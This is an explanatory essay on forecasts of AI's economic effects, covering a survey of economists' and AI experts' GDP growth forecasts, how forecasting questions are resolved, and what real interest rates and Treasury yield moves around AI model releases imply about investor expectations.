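*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The questions took about eight hours to answer on average.

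Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It cuts research projects from years to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

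An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The descriptions cover what AI can do, so respondents could assume that companies would be slow to use it.

Each economist gave probabilities for the three scenarios and a forecast of US GDP growth in each. The growth rates are averages for 2025–2029.

| Scenario | Average probability | Median growth forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
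|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 1.5–2.2% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.2–3.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 2.9–4.5% |
| All things considered | | 2.5% | 2.0–3.0% |

A five-year average can hide rapid growth at the end of the period. If the economy grows 2.4% a year for four years and 7% in the fifth, the average is 3.3%, the same as the economists' median forecast for rapid progress. The forecasts for 2045–2049 are more informative, because by then AI would have had about two decades to spread.

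| Group | All things considered | If progress is rapid | Typical 10th–90th percentile range if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

No group's median forecast comes near the 10% growth that Nadella proposed as a benchmark, even if AI outperforms people at most tasks. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, says rapid progress could bring "major increases in GDP growth", but the median economist expects it to add about one percentage point.

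One percentage point is still a lot by the standards of ordinary forecasting, since it would make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger than in the economists' all-things-considered forecast. Even without assuming rapid progress, the economists expect 2.5% growth in the late 2040s, which is higher than the 1.3% and 1.6% in the two official long-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison. With rapid progress, their median forecast for TFP growth in the same period is 2.5% a year, just short of the 2.7% at which AI would count as transformative under Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition.

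When economists explained why growth wouldn't rise more, they most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that rapid progress could reduce growth by putting people out of work or causing unrest.

The survey by Karger and colleagues has weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group selected for being well known. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the published figures are weighted to correct for this. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues concede that this may have kept forecasts close to those rates.

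### Combining the scenarios into one number

To turn forecasts for separate scenarios into one expectation, multiply each growth rate by the probability of its scenario and add the results. With the economists' figures:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5

This matches the 2.5% the economists gave when asked for a single forecast, so as a group they are consistent. The match is a little lucky, because the formula requires mean forecasts and these are medians.

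Mean and median forecasts can differ widely when there is a small chance of an enormous change. Suppose somebody accepts all the economists' figures but thinks that, if progress is rapid, there is a one-in-five chance of 20% growth. Expected growth in the rapid scenario rises to 0.8 × 3.3 + 0.2 × 20, or 6.6%, and the overall expectation rises to 2.9%. The median forecast for the rapid scenario barely moves, since four times out of five growth is still 3.3%. Two people can therefore report nearly the same median even if only one of them thinks explosive growth is possible.

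Readers can also substitute their own numbers. Someone who is 90% sure of rapid progress, and divides the other 10% between the slow and moderate scenarios in the economists' proportions, gets expected growth of 3.2% a year. Someone who keeps the economists' 14% probability of rapid progress but expects it to bring growth of 20% gets 4.8%. With the economists' probabilities, growth in the rapid scenario would have to be about 93% a year for overall expected growth to reach 15%.

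### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

In 2025, Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, economists forecast little extra growth because they expect weaker AI than AI researchers do. If that were the whole explanation, the two groups should give similar growth forecasts when they assume the same AI.

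For the late 2040s, AI experts' overall growth forecast is 0.5 percentage points above the economists'. When both groups assume rapid AI progress, the gap widens to 1.8 points. For 2025–2029, their overall forecasts are the same, but they differ by 0.4 points under rapid progress. The overall gaps are smaller because most respondents consider rapid progress unlikely, so the scenario in which the two groups disagree most has little weight.

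Karger and colleagues also divide the variation in economists' forecasts into four parts. They fit a probability distribution to each economist's answers, combine the slow and moderate scenarios into one, and calculate how much each kind of uncertainty or disagreement contributes. For growth in 2025–2029 the shares are:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Economists' own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
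| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement between economists therefore accounts for 16.4% of the variation, and nearly all of that disagreement is about how AI would affect the economy. Perhaps more importantly, the first row shows that an individual economist is typically much less certain about growth than the narrow range of median forecasts suggests.

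This calculation only compares economists with one another, so it can't settle the argument between economists and AI companies. The survey's AI experts were also more cautious than the people who make the boldest public claims. Because the scenarios stop at 2030, two people who agree about AI in 2030 can still expect very different AI in 2045, so some of the 1.8-point gap may come from disagreement about AI after 2030. Respondents may also have imagined different abilities when they read "rapid", although their written explanations suggest that most pictured something similar.

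Other evidence also suggests that the disagreement is about economics, though. A separate panel of experts surveyed in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability but made almost the same economic forecasts. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy debate what would happen once AI can do the vast majority of human tasks. They use the same definition of explosive growth, which has to last at least a decade, but Besiroglu gives it a 65% chance and Clancy 10–20%. Coey likewise traces the dispute to economic bottlenecks.

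Cunningham's explanation works better for the published estimates he was comparing than for economists' survey forecasts. Acemoglu's estimate covers less than 5% of tasks, while GATE assumes that AI will eventually do all of them, so we would expect very different answers even from people with identical views of economics. But most economists still don't forecast explosive growth when they are shown a description of much stronger AI.

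### What a forecasting question has to specify

On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, users submit predictions and earn points for accuracy. Each question needs a resolution rule, which states exactly what has to happen for the answer to count as yes. Small differences between rules can matter as much as differences between forecasters.

A forecast that the US economy will grow at least 4% in 2027 could be right or wrong depending on how growth is measured. Suppose output rises 0.5% a quarter throughout 2026 and 1% a quarter throughout 2027. Output in the last quarter of 2027 is then 4.1% above the last quarter of 2026, but average output in 2027 is only 3.3% above the 2026 average, because much of the faster growth comes too late in the year to have its full effect on the average.

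Anyone writing a forecasting question about GWP also has to specify how to convert currencies. Suppose rich countries grow 2% and the rest of the world grows 5%. If rich countries make up 60% of world output at market exchange rates, world output grows 3.2%. If they make up only 40% after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, it grows 3.8%. The difference is small relative to a 30% threshold but could easily change how a question with a 4% threshold resolves.

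The time period has an even larger effect. "GWP grows 15% in at least one year before 2050" is much more likely than "GWP growth averages 15% in the 2040s". A good rule would also specify the statistical agency and whether later revisions count, because revisions can change a quarter's growth rate by nearly a percentage point.

No rule can give forecasters a reason to account for the possibility that AI kills everyone, because nobody would be left to resolve the question. Long-run growth forecasts on these platforms are therefore best read as forecasts of growth if people survive.

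### Public predictions as forecasts

Business leaders rarely state how to judge whether their forecasts came true, but readers can often supply a reasonable rule. A forecast attributed to Elon Musk, of 4% US growth in 2027, already specifies a country and a year. The 10–15% growth attributed to Dario Amodei would be much faster, but nobody could score that forecast without a date, a country and a minimum duration.

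A single year of 4% growth wouldn't be strong evidence of an AI boom. If yearly growth averages 2.5% with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier example, it reaches 4% by chance in more than one year out of five. Growth of 10% is nearly four standard deviations above that average, so ordinary variation would almost never produce it.

A single number also doesn't show how confident the forecaster is. If forecasters give probabilities, one can grade them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose an executive gives 4% growth in 2027 a 60% chance and an economist gives it 20%. If it happens, the executive scores 0.16 and the economist 0.64. If it doesn't, they score 0.36 and 0.04. One result could be luck, so the comparison becomes useful only after many forecasts.

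Some claims go much further. O'Neill and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggests growth of 30% a year "and beyond" and possibly several doublings of the economy a year. They think he means by the end of the decade. Growth figures from before 2030 can help test this. If world growth rises smoothly from 3% in 2026 to 30% in 2030, it would reach about 5% in 2027, 9–10% in 2028 and 17% in 2029. A sudden jump in 2030 would also fit the claim, but growth still near 3% in 2028 should make people doubt it.

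The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted by O'Neill and colleagues, mainly expects growth to stay at 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. GDP statistics couldn't test the prediction about extinction in time to be useful.

Lists of forecasts sometimes include figures that nobody has predicted. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes forecasts of 0.1% to 30% extra growth a year over the next decade. In Cunningham's table, the 30% comes from Epoch AI's GATE model. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, says he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

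### What faster growth should do to interest rates

An investor who misjudges growth loses money, whereas people can exaggerate in a survey or an interview without penalty. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have therefore proposed using real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) to test whether investors expect transformative AI. Halperin also co-wrote Karger and colleagues' survey.

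Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. If most people feel this way, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings. A standard formula for the result is

real rate = impatience + γ × expected growth

Impatience is how much less people value the future just because it is later. Growth here means growth in consumption per person. γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they consume more. At γ = 1, a dollar is worth half as much to somebody who consumes twice as much. The table assumes impatience of 1% a year.

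| Expected growth | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 3.5% | 4.5% | 8% |
| 15% | 16% | 31% |
| 30% | 31% | 61% |

The same formula produces the 40% return on capital in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, where γ is 2 (4 + 2 × 18 = 40).

Extinction risk has a similar effect. Saving is pointless if nobody will be alive to spend the money, so a 5% yearly chance of extinction adds roughly 5 percentage points to the real rate. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by the economist Daniel Björkegren, explains that saving also matters less if people expect complete abundance. Interest rates should therefore rise if investors share either Aschenbrenner's hopes or Yudkowsky's fears, but a rise alone wouldn't show which.

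Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the theory with data from many countries. They find that medium-term real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth and where growth later turns out faster, according to Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). Earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship, but they used shorter-term rates or other ways of estimating expected inflation. The newer result makes the test more credible, but it comes from countries with ordinary growth rates, so it can't show that the formula still works at 15% growth.

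### How much the level of interest rates can rule out

Real yields on ten-year US Treasury bonds were around 2% in 2025, far from 16%. But investors don't have to be certain of a boom to take it seriously. Suppose they give a 10% chance to a future in which growth stays at 2% for five years and then runs at 15% for the next five. In the other 90% of cases, it stays at 2% throughout. With impatience of 1% and γ = 1, a bond that pays $1 in ten years is worth

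0.9 × e^(−0.30) + 0.1 × e^(−0.95) = $0.705

which corresponds to a real rate of 3.5%, only half a point higher than with no chance of a boom. If the chance were 50%, the rate would be 5.7%. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't consider a boom within ten years likely, but they are compatible with a 10% chance. If investors expected the boom to start after ten years, it would show up mainly in longer-term bonds.

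Low real interest rates are also consistent with the views of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, including any who are certain of rapid AI progress. When γ is 1, raising expected growth from 2.5% to 3.5% adds only one percentage point to the real rate. The interest-rate test therefore detects a belief in explosive growth much better than it detects a belief in powerful AI.

The formula isn't precise enough to read growth expectations straight from a bond yield. With 1% impatience and γ = 1, a 2% real rate would mean investors expected growth of only 1%, half the long-run US trend. More likely, other forces were holding rates down, such as an ageing population saving for retirement or foreign governments buying safe assets. These forces change slowly, so one way round the problem is to look at how yields move when news about AI arrives.

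### Bond yields around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi look at US Treasury yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. If investors had treated the releases as signs of faster growth ahead, yields should have risen.

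Andrews and Farboodi use a Metaculus question about when general AI will arrive to separate good news about AI from bad. They count a release as good news if the median predicted date moved earlier around that time. Yields fell mainly around good-news releases, and the smaller falls around the others weren't statistically significant. They suggest that yields didn't rise around the other releases because even those may have been mildly good news, since forecasts for some other questions about AI improved.

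With only 30 releases, the results could be due to chance. Andrews and Farboodi compare the real release dates with randomly chosen dates in the same year. They also leave out up to three releases at a time, and control for economic surprises and for events such as Federal Reserve meetings. The falls around good-news releases remain large, though they aren't significant in every test.

The releases are also close together. Thirty windows of 30 trading days add up to 900 days, but the whole period has fewer than 800, so many windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the overlapping effects, which helps but doesn't make up for the lack of quiet periods between releases.

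The simplest explanation is that releases made investors expect less growth. With γ = 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. The second number is twice the first because γ multiplies growth but not that chance.

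Taken literally, these effects are too large to believe. Thirty releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points, most of the 2% trend, unless other news had raised it in between. It would also be odd for investors to become more pessimistic about growth mainly when AI was progressing faster than expected.

A smaller chance of extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation either. It would change the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds with the same maturity by the same proportion, so the gap between their yields would stay the same. But Kung and Paron report in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that this gap, a common measure of expected inflation, also narrowed around 17 of the releases.

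### Why good news could lower yields

Kung and Paron think investors may have become more optimistic about growth. Faster growth raises US tax revenue much more than it raises government spending, so the government becomes a safer borrower and can pay less interest. They cite Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion on programmes such as Social Security and Medicare.

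They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully took it into account. Yields fell by an average of only 0.09 points over the fifteen days around each of the 17 releases. These figures imply that an average release would have raised expected growth by 0.013 points.

Their exact numbers are shaky, since a note to the same article puts the fall in yields at about 1 point rather than 0.7. The argument also requires Congress not to give away the extra revenue. Kung and Paron point out that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

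Unequal gains provide another explanation. The interest-rate formula depends on the expected consumption growth of people who trade bonds, which can differ greatly from growth in the whole economy. If AI is expected to make shareholders much richer while bondholders' consumption grows only 1% a year, the formula with γ = 1 gives a real rate of 2% however fast GDP grows. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Maresca in which good news about AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets and makes everyone else expect to consume less. They also cite Caballero, who argues that AI's gains may go to wealthy households that save a lot, which would increase demand for safe bonds.

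Björkegren's study offers some support for this kind of explanation. Andrews and Farboodi report that he finds yields fall when companies release models they keep under their own control, but rise when they release models that anyone can download. Investors may expect freely available models to spread the gains more widely, or they may consider such models more dangerous, since a higher risk of extinction also raises interest rates.

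Uncertainty could also lower rates, because people save more when they are unsure about the future. In the standard formula, this reduces the real rate by ½γ²σ², where σ is the standard deviation of consumption growth. With γ = 2, raising σ from 2 to 10 percentage points lowers the rate by nearly 2 points. Andrews and Farboodi find little sign that uncertainty explains the fall in yields around model releases, but it could still hide a rise in expected growth over longer periods.

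| Explanation for lower yields after a release | What investors would have concluded |
|---|---|
| Slower growth | Growth will be 0.049 points lower |
| Fewer extreme outcomes | The yearly chance of extinction or abundance is 0.098 points lower |
| Safer government finances | Growth will be about 0.013 points higher |
| Unequal gains | Total growth may be higher, but not for the people who set bond prices |

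A fall in yields can therefore mean that markets expect either more growth or less. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right, so the falling yields don't prove that markets expect AI to disappoint.

### Whether investors are paying attention

Bond investors might not have thought much about explosive growth. If so, low interest rates would be weak evidence about whether it is coming. Investors' reaction to model releases is some evidence that they aren't completely inattentive, but they could react to each release and still misjudge where AI is heading.

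Anyone convinced that the market is wrong has a strong incentive to bet against it. If the real yield on a 30-year bond with no interest payments rises from 2% to 5%, its price falls by 58%. Someone who had bet on a fall would make a large profit, and enough bets like this would push yields up before the boom began. But the bet could lose money for years if the boom came late, and investors who borrowed to place it might have to close it before yields rose.

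Other markets suggest more optimism. Andrews and Farboodi cite a study by Wachter and Wachter, who argue that technology companies' huge spending on AI makes sense only if they expect rapid GDP growth, though with great uncertainty. Share prices are harder to interpret because they depend on companies' future profits as well as interest rates. A company's shares can rise because investors expect it to take customers from its rivals, which has no effect on total growth.

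Betting on extinction is harder still. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone in 2035 might borrow heavily and spend the money now, but lenders limit how much people can borrow without collateral. Shorting long-term bonds would pay off only if yields rose early enough to spend the profit. Interest rates could therefore stay low even if many investors thought the risk was high.
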